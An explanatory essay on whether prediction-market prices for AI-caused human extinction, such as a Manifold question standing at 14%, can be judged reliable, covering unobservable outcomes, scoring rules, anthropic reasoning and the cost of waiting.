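# Can a prediction market's price on AI-caused human extinction be unreliable when no outcome is ever observed?

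## How does a prediction market on AI-caused extinction work?

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. People therefore usually read a share's price as the probability of the event, so a share that pays $1 and sells for 20 cents corresponds to a 20% chance. Supporters have long argued that such markets pool knowledge that no single expert holds. An essay in Asterisk (2026) by a former chief technology officer of the forecasting site Metaculus puts trading on the two largest exchanges, Polymarket and Kalshi, at billions of dollars a month.

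In a few of these markets, traders bet on whether artificial intelligence will kill every human being. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance above 10% within the next decade. He also quotes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. A market price may be better than one person's guess, because traders who guess badly lose something. But if AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to record the result or collect the winnings, so it is unclear how reliable the price is.

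### How trading sets a price

Manifold is a website where users bet play money, called mana, on questions that other users write. One user, James Dillard, opened the question "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100?". On 12 June 2026, a listing of Dillard's markets showed it at 14%, with 814 traders and a trading volume of 4.2 million mana (the listing prints a dollar sign).

A trader can buy two kinds of share. A YES share pays one unit of mana (M$1) if the event happens, and a NO share pays M$1 if it does not. A pair with one of each is worth M$1 whatever happens. According to *Binary markets*, an older page of Manifold's documentation, Manifold converts a YES and a NO share held by the same trader into mana. At a price of 14%, a YES share costs M$0.14 and a NO share costs M$0.86.

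Suppose the price is p and a trader believes the true probability is q. A YES share costs her p and returns q on average, so she expects to gain q − p. A NO share costs 1 − p and returns 1 − q on average, so she expects to gain p − q. One of the two trades looks profitable to her unless p and q are equal. The FAQ on Manifold gives the example of an election market at 50%: somebody who puts the chance at 60% buys YES at $0.50 and expects to make $0.10 a share. By the same arithmetic, a trader who gives AI-caused extinction a 5% chance expects M$0.09 from each NO share in Dillard's market, and one who gives it 30% expects M$0.16 from each YES share. (Or would, if these shares paid out the way election shares do.)

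Each purchase moves the price. On Manifold, traders often buy from an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of YES and NO shares and sells them by formula. In a simple version, the formula keeps the number of YES shares multiplied by the number of NO shares constant, and the YES price equals the number of NO shares divided by the total. A pool of 860 YES and 140 NO gives a price of 14%. If a trader spends M$20 on YES, the program adds 20 shares of each kind to the pool, then gives her YES shares until the product returns to its original value. She gets 127.5 shares at just under M$0.16 each, and the price rises to about 17.5%. If she thinks the true chance is 30%, she has reason to keep buying until the price reaches 30% or she has staked as much as she wants to.

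This is why people read the price as a probability. Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ* gives the example of a share that pays $1 if the sun rises tomorrow, on sale for 20 cents. Anyone could quintuple their money by the next morning, so buyers would quickly push the price up. Traders should correct less absurd errors in the same way, and those who were right are paid at resolution, when the question's outcome is officially decided. Another of Dillard's questions was whether the Associated Press would call the 2024 US presidential election on election night. Everybody had the answer by the next day, and he resolved the question.

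A trader corrects a wrong price because she expects the question to resolve, expects to be alive when it does, and thinks the payment is worth the wait. Election markets meet these conditions so easily that explanations of prediction markets rarely list them.

### What each share pays in the end

If humanity survives to 2100, Dillard, or whoever manages his questions by then, resolves the market NO. Each NO share pays M$1 and each YES share pays nothing. Someone who bought NO at M$0.86 in June 2026 would then have made M$0.14 per share, or about 16% over 73.5 years. The bar for NO can be very low. A related Manifold question about extinction from any cause by 2030 resolves NO if a single biological human is alive anywhere in the observable universe on that date.

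On Manifold, each YES share is nominally worth M$1 if AI kills everyone. But the person who created the question has to resolve it, and that person and all the shareholders would be dead. In the comments under the 2030 question, one user confirms that extinction should count as YES but cannot promise that anyone will implement the resolution. The rules of Manifold's *Will climate change wipe out humanity by 2100* leave the decision to any remaining intelligent non-human beings, in the hope that they get it right. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists a market on whether an AI that had wiped out humanity would resolve the applicable markets correctly.

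A more serious exception is mind uploading. If all humans had uploaded their minds into computers, no biological humans would remain, and under the wording of the 2030 question, the uploaded YES bettors could collect. NO holders can also be right and go unpaid, though this case gets less attention. If a pandemic in which AI played no part killed everyone in 2080, the correct answer to Dillard's question would be NO, but no NO holders would be alive to collect.

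The platform may also close before the market resolves. A site with a 2% chance of closing each year has only about a 23% chance of lasting until 2100. The Defiant's *Two Prediction Markets Shut Down Hours Apart* reports that two startups, Trepa and Fireplace, announced in August 2026 that they were winding down and gave users until 30 September to withdraw their money. Mana is harder to recover because it is not money. Manifold's documentation allows a creator to resolve a question N/A, which cancels every trade and returns the stakes, or to resolve it to a probability. A resolution at 14% would pay M$0.14 on YES and M$0.86 on NO. But both methods pay in mana, which is of little use if it is about to disappear along with the site. Mana could disappear even sooner, since Manifold users have been betting in 2026 on the site's next change of business model, and at one point they gave an 11%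 chance that the change would replace mana.

### Play money, real money and no money

For a while, Manifold ran both play money and a "sweepstakes" currency that winners could exchange for dollars. In March 2025 it told its investors that it had shut the sweepstakes down. They had been a legally tested way around a US ban on election and sports markets, but a change in the regulatory climate had made them much less necessary. Michigan Public (2026) carried a report that Meta, the owner of Facebook, is also building a play-money prediction app, called Arena, in which users will bet on news and trending topics.

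Customers of Polymarket and Kalshi bet real money on questions that the exchange chooses. Sport accounts for roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, according to Asterisk, and sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections account for over 80% of Polymarket's. Both exchanges also list questions about AI, and most of the money on those is bet on which laboratory will have the top model on a given date.

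Metaculus is a forecasting platform where users state probabilities instead of trading. The site combines these into a community forecast and scores them once the answer is known. In late 2025, the community forecast was 1% on *Will humans go extinct before 2100* (jzima, 2017), which covers extinction from any cause and had about 1,700 forecasters. It was 2% on a narrower question with 76 forecasters, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024). Both are far below Manifold's 14%, though the questions and the crowds differ. Metaculus users don't have to lock up money until 2100, which removes one obstacle to answering honestly, but the final score arrives no sooner than a payout would, and it never arrives if everyone is dead.

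### Does any real-money exchange list extinction?

As of October 2026, neither Kalshi nor Polymarket seems to offer a contract on human extinction, from AI or anything else. It is hard to be certain because there are so many contracts. *Trading On Tomorrow* (2026), a paper by the law firm Katten and the economics consultancy NERA, counts 1,198,210 listings on one leading platform between October 2020 and May 2026. The closest contract is probably Kalshi's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, which has a 2027 deadline and had drawn only $27,258 in trading by February 2026.

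One reason is that an exchange would have to choose to host a real-money contract on extinction, since, according to Asterisk, only Manifold lets ordinary users create their own markets. Recent experience suggests that exchanges are reluctant to do so. Polymarket has run markets on nuclear detonations, but *Everything is gambling now* (2026), citing 404 Media, reports that the exchange took down a new one within hours, after close to a million dollars of trading.

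Kalshi accepted $54 million in bets on when Ayatollah Ali Khamenei would lose power in Iran. American and Israeli air strikes then killed him on 28 February 2026. The Nation's *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything* (2026) recounts that Kalshi said it did not allow betting on death, cancelled the wagers and issued refunds. The traders who had been right were furious. If an exchange will not pay out on a single death, a contract on human extinction looks difficult to launch.

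In January 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* described American regulators as relaxed about sports betting but unfriendly towards markets that might seem insensitive, such as bets on wars. The law allows the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these markets, to block contracts that involve war, terrorism or assassination if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The law does not name extinction, so an exchange that wanted to offer a market on it could argue that the rule doesn't apply.

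Switching to dollars would not solve the basic problem. As the forum post *Probability of AI-caused disaster* points out, someone who bets on human extinction cannot enjoy the winnings in either currency.

### One-sided questions

A one-sided question is one that people can only ever observe resolving one way. Dillard's question is an example because, leaving aside uploaded people, living people may one day see it resolve NO but never YES. The usual test of a forecast is therefore unavailable. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who made forecasting a measurable skill, asks forecasters to tie their prediction to something objective, set a deadline and wait. Harford calls this "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the prediction is the death of all humans.

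Dillard's market has two defects that are easy to confuse. A Manifold user raises both in one paragraph of *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, complaining that YES holders can win mana only if they are dead, and that NO holders must wait so long that they would do better to put their mana elsewhere.

The first defect is that nobody can observe a YES outcome, so people who bet on NO can never be recorded as wrong, and people who hold YES shares to the end can never be paid. Somebody who buys YES at 14% and sells at 20% does make a real profit (in mana), but it comes from the next buyer, who takes over the same unpayable claim.

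The second defect is that a NO resolution may come too late to matter to anyone trading now. People could observe this outcome, and traders would be paid. But a trader who is forty in 2026 would be well over a hundred by then, and the mana would sit idle in the meantime.

Either defect can occur without the other. A question about extinction by 2030 has only the first, because NO can resolve in little more than three years but nobody could ever observe a YES. A question about whether a city will stand on Mars in 2100 has only the second, because bettors must wait until 2100 but people will be able to see either answer. A shorter deadline therefore helps only the NO bettors in an extinction market.

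Asking about a smaller disaster addresses the first defect, but perhaps only partly. Up to 95% of humanity could be alive to resolve Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*. But one commenter there objected that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone. If that is right, a YES bettor gets paid only in the narrow case where AI kills half a billion people and Manifold can still settle its markets.

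## Can a probability be wrong if the outcome is never observed?

If people are alive in 2100, that will not show that 14% was too high a price in 2026, because an event with a 14% chance fails to happen 86% of the time. If AI has killed everyone, nobody will be left to judge whether 14% was too low. The price could still be wrong, because people mean at least four different things when they call a probability wrong, and not all of them depend on seeing what happened.

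### Four ways for a probability to be wrong

The simplest test is to compare the probability with the outcome. This can show that a forecast of 0% or 100% was wrong, but any forecast in between is compatible with either result, though 90% looks better than 60% once the event has happened. People alive in 2031 can refute a forecast of certain extinction by 2030, but nobody can refute a forecast of 0%, because extinction would leave no one to do so.

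Forecasters more often test many probabilities at once. A person is well calibrated if about one in ten of the events she gives a 10% chance happen, about three in ten of those she gives a 30% chance happen, and so on. Forecasts of extinction can't be tested this way because there are no observed extinctions to count. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about the chance of various global catastrophes. They quote the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that nobody can verify apocalyptic predictions by experiment, "at least not more than once".

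A larger sample would not help either. If 1,000 inhabited planets each had a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone there by 2100, about 900 would survive. Even if the survivors pooled their records, they would find an extinction rate of 0%, and a forecast of 0% would look perfect. Only someone who could also see the roughly 100 dead planets would learn that 10% was right.

A probability can also be wrong given the evidence people had when they stated it. Suppose a machine draws one ball from an urn that holds 10 red balls and 90 white ones, then burns it before anybody can look. The right probability that the ball was red is 10%. Someone who has counted the balls and says 60% is wrong, even though nobody will ever learn this ball's colour. Before the draw, 10% would still be the right probability if the machine blew up the building whenever it drew red.

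Finally, a probability can contradict other probabilities from the same source. If a crowd gave AI a 20% chance of wiping out humanity by 2050 and a 14% chance of doing so by 2100, at least one of the numbers would be wrong, because anything that happens by 2050 has also happened by 2100. Anyone could spot this error before either date. But coherence rules out few forecasts, since 3% and 4% for the two dates are coherent, and so are 60% and 80%.

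A price on extinction can therefore still be judged by its fit with the evidence and its coherence with other probabilities. It can be compared with the outcome only if humanity survives, and its calibration cannot be tested at all.

### Why scoring stops working

Forecasting platforms try to reward honest answers with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. A common one is the Brier score, or squared error. If she reports a probability q, she loses (1 − q)² when the event happens and q² when it doesn't.

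Say she believes the chance is 10%. Her expected loss is 0.1(1 − q)² + 0.9q², which simplifies to (q − 0.1)² + 0.09. This is smallest when q is 0.1, so she does best by reporting 10%.

Now let the event be human extinction. If it happens, nobody calculates her score, so the first term disappears and leaves 0.9q². This is smallest when q is 0.

| Report | Expected loss if people score both outcomes | Expected loss if people score only survival |
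|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.009 |
| 30% | 0.130 | 0.081 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.225 |

The forecaster's belief no longer affects which report is best for her. Even if she thinks extinction is 90% likely, her expected loss from reporting a probability of q is 0.1q², which is lowest when she reports 0%.

Using the logarithmic score instead doesn't help. Under this rule, a forecaster who gives an event probability q loses −ln(q) if it happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, so the penalty for giving 0% to something that happens is infinite. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give this as the reason Metaculus adopted the rule. But after an extinction, nobody would be left to impose the penalty. A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% therefore expects a penalty of −0.9 ln(1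 − q), which is again smallest when q is zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scoring pushes estimates up instead. The logarithmic score penalizes underestimates of rare events so severely, they say, that a forecaster who is unsure of the risk should rationally choose the higher end of her range. Estimates from unsure forecasters would then be too high.

 

This is doubtful even for risks that people can observe. The essay concedes in a footnote that the forecast with the best expected score is the mean of the forecaster's range. If she gives equal weight to one in a million and 10%, the mean is about 5%, which is also her probability that the event will happen. For extinction, the argument fails outright because it depends on a penalty that forecasters never receive.

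None of this shows that forecasters actually push their answers towards zero. In the example, the dishonest forecaster reduces her expected loss by only 0.009, and she would have to wait decades for it. Many people will say what they think. The community forecasts of 1% and 2% on Metaculus may be honest, but no future score can confirm that they are.

### What survival shows

Suppose that in 2026 one person gives a 1% chance that AI kills everyone by 2030, and another gives 50%. In 2030 everyone is alive. The first person gave this outcome a 99% chance and the second gave it 50%. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, survival is evidence for the first forecast over the second by a ratio of 99 to 50, or about 2 to 1. Someone who had considered the two equally credible should now put about 66% on the first.

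Most real disagreements are narrower. If the forecasts were 5% and 13%, survival would favour the lower one by 0.95 to 0.87, or about 1.09 to 1. The onlooker's confidence in the lower forecast would rise from 50% to 52%. To reach odds of 20 to 1, she would need to see humanity survive about 34 such periods, each with an independent risk.

Extinction would distinguish between the forecasts much better, favouring 13% over 5% by 2.6 to 1 and 50% over 1% by 50 to 1, but nobody would be able to use the information. Waiting until 2100 doesn't solve this problem. When Dillard or his successor resolves the market NO, that outcome will favour even a forecast of 0% over the price of 14% by only 1.16 to 1.

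How humanity survives may be more informative than the fact that it does. Beard and colleagues describe a proposal by the risk analyst Gordon Woo to consider near misses, because a historical record is likely to contain too few very rare events. A market would resolve NO after either a quiet decade or one in which engineers barely regained control of a dangerous system, but people should estimate the risk very differently in the two cases.

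Survival is also hard to interpret because people react to forecasts. If a high price frightened governments into action that prevented extinction, the price would look too high afterwards. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contrasts AI with asteroids. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. But AI exists only because people build it, and trying to make it controllable is part of building it, so there is no obvious "do nothing" case for comparison.

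### Is survival evidence if nobody could have seen the alternative?

Some people would reject even the 1.09 to 1 ratio. They argue that nobody could observe that humanity had died out, so the observation that it is still here was guaranteed, and a guaranteed observation cannot favour one forecast over another.

The usual counterexample is a story by the philosopher John Leslie. A firing squad of expert marksmen shoots at a prisoner, and they all miss. She should suspect that they missed on purpose, even though she wouldn't be alive to wonder about it if they had hit her. Suppose she had thought there was a one in a thousand chance that they had agreed to miss, and a one in a billion chance that a squad trying to kill her would fail. She should now put the odds at about a million to one in favor of an agreement. Her inability to observe her own death doesn't affect this update, which depends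 only on how likely she was to survive in each case.

The analogy may not hold for the distant past. The prisoner could have written down her expectations before the shots, but nobody was around to make forecasts before the disasters that might have prevented human evolution. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that the record of such disasters is misleading because we can only observe histories that allowed us to exist.

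"Anthropic Shadow" models a catastrophe, such as a supervolcanic eruption, that has probability P of happening in some period. If it happens, humans survive with probability Q. Given that humans exist today, the probability that the eruption happened is PQ / (1 − P + PQ). With P at 0.5 and Q at 0.1, this is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%, so the true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times what the past would suggest. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. The paper concludes that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone.

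Ćirković and colleagues use this to attack a well-known argument by the physicists Hut and Rees, who reasoned that particle accelerators are safe because cosmic rays have bombarded the Earth and Moon at far higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. They reply that any observers would find themselves on an intact planet, however dangerous the collisions were. They concentrate on natural hazards and mention AI only as an example of a man-made one, but Q is zero for AI-caused extinction by definition. If their argument is sound and carries over to AI, people could learn nothing about the risk from a century of living safely with advanced AI.

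Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks the factor of 5.5 comes from solving the wrong problem. Someone who already knew that eruptions had a 50% chance per period, and that humans had survived, should expect to find eruptions in only about one period in eleven. But geologists know how often eruptions happened and want to work out the chance.

Suppose they find one eruption in eleven periods, and humans survived it. If the true chance is 1/2, the probability of this record is 11 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.05%. If the true chance is 1/11, it is 11 × (1/11) × 0.1 × (10/11)¹⁰, or about 3.9%. The record is therefore roughly 72 times as likely if the chance is 1/11 as it is if the chance is 1/2. The 0.1 chance of surviving the eruption appears in both calculations and cancels out, so people who have counted the eruptions learn nothing more about their frequency from having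 survived them.

Thomas makes the same point with the example of a man who tosses a coin to find out whether it is biased. His dog sometimes barks when the coin lands heads, but happens to stay silent throughout. If the man has counted the heads, he can ignore the dog's silence.

However, the man could have heard a bark, whereas nobody on Earth could have found a fatal eruption in their own past. To test whether this matters, Thomas imagines a Martian called Jill, who studies the Earth and is in no danger from its volcanoes. She could have found the Earthlings extinct, so she takes their survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack, an Earthling, has the same information and also knows that he is Jack and not Jill. That extra fact has no bearing on volcanoes, so he should arrive at the same estimate.

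Real survivorship bias comes from how a sample is chosen. Thomas describes a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is not evidence about the diet, because he would have found centenarians anyway. If he had chosen ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, it would be good evidence. The 900 planets in the comparison are like the centenarians, but a forecaster who writes down a number in 2026 and is alive in 2030 is more like one of the young people.

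Others have reached similar conclusions. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, defends the plain use of historical frequencies but notes that many clever people disagree. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* considers two equally likely kinds of universe, one in which humanity had a 1% chance of avoiding nuclear extinction in the Cold War and one in which it had a 90% chance. It uses the self-sampling assumption, under which people reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist, to conclude that people alive afterwards should favour the safer kind by 90 to 1.

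The dispute isn't quite settled. Thomas relies on the principle that people should normally match their beliefs to known chances, which he developed in *Doomsday and objective chance* (2021), and he expects some philosophers to object to how he applies it. One could also revive the argument for an anthropic shadow by supposing that there are many inhabited planets and comparing ourselves only with observers who live as late in history as we do, since some would exist however high the risk was. But this comparison seems arbitrary, and it ignores the fact that our own planet survived.

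Thomas has the stronger argument, and it is stronger still for AI forecasts than for ancient volcanoes, because the forecasters, like the prisoner, were alive beforehand. But this makes little difference in practice, because survival is strong evidence only after long exposure to a risk, and people have had advanced AI for only a short time. By contrast, Thomas discusses a calculation in which 200,000 years of human survival favour a natural extinction rate of one in 100 million per year over a rate of 7 in 100,000 by about a million to one.

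### Does the evidence support any number?

If we can learn so little from survival, a price on extinction has to rest on other evidence, and somebody has to judge what that evidence supports. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can do this well enough to justify government policy. In their view, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in three ways: by pointing to how often similar things have happened, by deriving the number from a theory both trust, or by asking the sceptic to rely on the forecaster's judgement.

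Researchers can use past data and theory to estimate the risk of human extinction from an asteroid. They have data on thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls with size to estimate how often a huge one should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. There is also no accepted theory from which to calculate the risk. That leaves estimates based on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

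Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that forecasters could not earn trust with a good record. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. One always reports the true probability. The other does too, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the first forecaster is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare risks.

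This overstates the problem. The numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores more than the small difference in skill does. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either rule, and only about 1,000 of those would concern events below 1%. An easier check is to look at one forecaster's record. If she gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, she has either been unlucky or exaggerated, because the chance of that is only about 5% if her numbers are right. The real obstacle is that nobody has 300 separate extinction risks to check, and skill with other rare events may not carry over.

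Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, that a one-off event can in principle have a probability. They object that these particular numbers lack support.

Defenders of subjective probability answer that a belief can be better or worse supported even when it isn't based on a frequency. Suppose two people both put AI-caused extinction at 10%. One has separately estimated the chance that somebody builds AI capable of overpowering humanity, the chance that it would try, and the chance that people would fail to stop it. The other chose 10% because it is a round number. If new experiments make it look less likely that such an AI would try, the first person knows how to revise her estimate and the other doesn't. Beard and colleagues similarly argue that people who state a subjective probability have to set out their reasons, which others can then challenge.

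Even well-reasoned estimates can differ widely. Beard and colleagues cite a dispute over the chance that research on modified flu viruses would cause a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the same simple model as Fouchier, but their estimate differed from his by a factor of more than ten million. If that can happen with laboratory accidents, which do have a track record, a step-by-step estimate for AI could be very wrong.

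Another reply is that people cannot avoid probabilities by declining to state them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk, which is also a forecast about something unprecedented. A reader commenting on the essay asked why the uncertainty shouldn't apply to both sides. I think this objection works against their claim about restrictions, but not against their main argument, which is about who has to justify what.

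They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must defend their probability estimates.

For the same reason, they leave aside the ways forecasters might underestimate the risk. That may be a sensible rule for making laws, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether 14% is too high or too low, because she has to look for mistakes in both directions.

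In most of science, people's starting beliefs hardly matter because their views converge as evidence accumulates. Beard and colleagues point out that evidence on existential risks is so sparse that starting beliefs keep much of their influence. Two careful people could read everything about AI risk and settle on probabilities of 1% and 14% without either making an error the other could identify.

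It is easier to show that a price has failed to respond to news. Suppose researchers proved that they could keep any AI system under control, and Dillard's market stayed at 14%. Either the price before the proof or the price after it would have to be wrong, even if nobody could say which.

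## What price would traders set if they cared only about profit?

Evidence affects a market price only when somebody trades on it, and people usually trade to make money. Suppose that everyone in Dillard's market wants only profit, and values money only while alive to spend it. Then a trader who gives AI-caused extinction a 30% chance has no reason to hold a YES share to the end, even at M$0.14. She will be dead in every case where the share is worth M$1, and she will lose what she paid in every other case, so the same is true at any other price.

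The same reasoning applies, more weakly, to every question whose answer has some connection with extinction.

### When extinction cancels a bet

Let E be the event that people are betting on, and let X be the extinction of humanity before the bet pays out. P(X|E) is the probability of extinction given that E happens. Assume for now that extinction cancels the bet and returns every stake. A trader who buys YES at price p then gets 1 if E happens and humanity survives, gets p back if everyone dies, and otherwise gets nothing. She breaks even when

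p = P(E and not X) + P(X) × p

Solving for p gives

p = P(E) × (1 − P(X|E)) / (1 − P(X)) = P(E | not X)

In words, she should pay what the share would be worth if she knew for certain that the world would not end.

Suppose a bet pays $1 if a fair die lands on 4, 5 or 6, and a roll of 1 kills everybody. The chance of winning is 50%, the chance of extinction is one in six, and the two never happen together. Three of the five rolls that leave anybody alive win the bet, so the break-even price is 0.5 / (5/6), or 60 cents. This is 10 cents more than an ordinary 50% bet is worth.

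If E is extinction itself, P(X|X) is 1, so the top of the fraction is zero and so is the price. This holds for any trader who isn't certain of extinction. A trader who puts extinction at 1% and one who puts it at 90% would both pay nothing for YES and up to M$1 for NO.

Most questions about AI fall somewhere in between. Suppose traders think there is a 40% chance that somebody builds superintelligent AI by 2035, and that a quarter of those cases end in extinction before the exchange can pay anybody. The overall risk of extinction is then 10%, and the break-even price is 0.4 × 0.75 / 0.9, or 33%, which is seven points too low. For a treaty to halt AI development, the price would be too high. If the treaty has a 30% chance of passing, and the risk of extinction is 2% with the treaty and 10% overall, traders should pay almost 33 cents a share, which is nearly three points too high.

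These distortions are small for questions that end within a year, unless traders think extinction within the year is quite likely. They also depend on whether the exchange pays out before a catastrophe. If it pays in April on a bet that a system would launch in March, a catastrophe five years later does not cancel the bet.

The formula can also quantify the objection to markets on smaller disasters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for arguing that AI will probably kill everyone, raised that objection in a comment on Manifold's question about AI killing more than 5% of humans. If the true chance of such a disaster is 10%, and four in five such disasters would leave no survivors, the break-even price is 0.02 / 0.92, or about 2%.

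The weak part of the model is the refund. Nobody returns stakes after extinction, so a trader who dies before her question resolves loses her money. The formula still holds if she would otherwise have left the money in a bank, because savings would be just as useless to her once she was dead, but it fails if she would have spent it. In the die example, she would then pay only 50 cents for YES and 33 cents for NO, so she would buy neither at a price between 50% and 67%. In an extinction market, she would buy NO only when the price was above her own estimate of the risk. Someone who believes the risk is 30% would do better to spend 86 cents on something she can enjoy now than on a NO share with a 70% chance of paying her a dollar.

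### The cost of waiting

Most people who trade for profit are investing money they wouldn't otherwise spend now, so a NO share at M$0.86 looks to them like a sure profit. They should keep buying until the price of YES is close to zero. But the price in Dillard's market has stayed well above zero, and the obvious explanation is the market's resolution date.

A NO share bought at M$0.86 would earn 16% by 2100, or only 0.2% a year. If mana were money and could earn 4% a year elsewhere, M$0.86 would grow to about M$15 by 2100. To match that rate, a trader would pay no more than M$0.056 for a NO share, so she would buy one only if the YES price were above 94%. If the question ended in three years, she would pay up to M$0.89 and start buying NO at a YES price of about 11%.

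An optimist and a pessimist about AI will start buying NO at the same price. Suppose a trader thinks the probability of extinction is x. A NO share pays her 1 with probability 1 − x. If the YES price is p, she could instead put the 1 − p that a NO share costs into the savings account. It would grow to (1 − p) × 1.04ᵀ after T years, but she would be alive to withdraw it only with the same probability, 1 − x. Both expected payoffs are multiplied by 1 − x, so it cancels when she compares them.

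In a market that ends in 2100, traders who care only about profit and own no YES shares have no reason to trade at any price between 0% and 94%. Those who own YES shares should sell them at any price they can get. If a creator opened such a market at 50% and no other kind of trader ever visited, the price would still be 50% decades later.

All distant questions have a band like this. Let D be what a trader would pay today for a guaranteed payment of 1 at resolution. If she thinks an ordinary event has probability q, she will buy YES when its price is below q × D, and she will buy NO when the price of YES is above 1 − (1 − q) × D. Between those two prices, she does nothing. If money earns 4%, the bands are as follows.

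| Question | Band if traders believe 14% | Band if traders believe 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary event, three years away | 12% to 24% | 44% to 56% |
| Extinction, three years away | 0% to 11% | 0% to 11% |
| Ordinary event, in 2100 | 1% to 95% | 3% to 97% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0% to 94% | 0% to 94% |

For 2100, a market on extinction is hardly worse than a market on a city on Mars, because the long wait causes nearly all the unreliability in both. With a three-year deadline, traders who believe an ordinary event has a 50% chance will keep its price fairly close to 50%, but traders who believe the same about extinction will push its price below 11%. A shorter deadline does narrow the band for extinction, but toward zero instead of toward what traders believe.

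There is good evidence that waiting distorts real prices. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, describe a Polymarket question on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, NO traded at around $0.96. A buyer would make about 4.2%, but would have to leave the money in the market for most of the year. Since a YES and a NO share together cost $1, the discount on NO appeared as a 4% chance that he would return.

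To measure the effect, Gebele and Matthes looked for Polymarket contracts where one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row and had not reversed sharply afterwards. These near-certain contracts traded lower the further off the payment was. When they adjusted prices for a discount estimated from the highest-priced contracts, between 48% and 88% of that pattern disappeared. They say the discount includes lost interest and the risk that the platform fails or settles the question wrongly, and it may also include some real doubt about the outcome.

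A required return of 4% is therefore probably too low. In late 2024, a trader commenting under a Manifold question about UFOs pointed out that Kalshi's contract on the presidency had stayed between 96.5 and 97.5 cents for days after the election, when the winner was no longer in serious doubt. Kalshi was due to pay about two months later, so traders were passing up a return of roughly 20% a year.

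Good traders on Manifold do very well on short bets, which are the alternative to long ones. In the comments under Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), an announcement about loans, one user reports making about M$4,000 a month on a net worth of around M$121,000, or roughly 3% a month. For someone who can do that reliably, a three-year bet against extinction makes sense only if the YES price is above about 65%.

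### Too low or too high?

People often conclude that prices on extinction must be too low, because only NO bets can win. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* takes this view and uses it to partly explain a gap between two Manifold questions on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030. One stood at 5% and the other at 13%. Yudkowsky, who wrote the second, had promised to cancel it in 2027 if people were still alive, so its traders were betting on where the price would go before then.

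The post's second explanation, that Yudkowsky's question attracts people who agree with him, may be the better one. A NO share bought at M$0.95 gains about 5%, which beats 4% a year only if it pays within about 16 months. Profit-seekers who were prepared to hold NO until 2030 therefore had no reason to push the price as low as 5%. Other people must have done most of that, perhaps because they thought 5% was about right.

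Economists who study distant questions usually worry about the opposite error, that unlikely events will be overpriced. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) describes a model by Antweiler that shows why this happens. When a share worth 20 cents is two cents too cheap, someone who buys YES makes 11.1%. When it is two cents too expensive, someone who buys NO must put up 78 cents and makes about 2.5%. Both may be right about the odds, but after a year or two of lost interest only the YES buyer has a reason to trade, so low prices drift up towards 50%. Page and Clemen found this pattern in more than 500,000 transactions from 1,787 markets on Intrade, an earlier exchange.

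The size of the effect is uncertain. Maresca gives Page and Clemen's estimate as 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points, and extends Antweiler's model to get about 6. His own figure is only 0.72 points. He had language models trade in simulated markets that lasted either four days or two years, and compared the prices with a true probability he had set. Traders in both versions had the same information, which separates the effect of a market's length from the effect of people knowing less about distant events, as they do in real markets. But language models may trade more rationally than people do, and two years is much shorter than the 73 years at issue here.

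Antweiler's mechanism doesn't apply to extinction, because it relies on YES buyers who expect to collect. Without them, nothing raises a low price. Antweiler's other point, that correcting a high price costs too much to be worth it, still applies.

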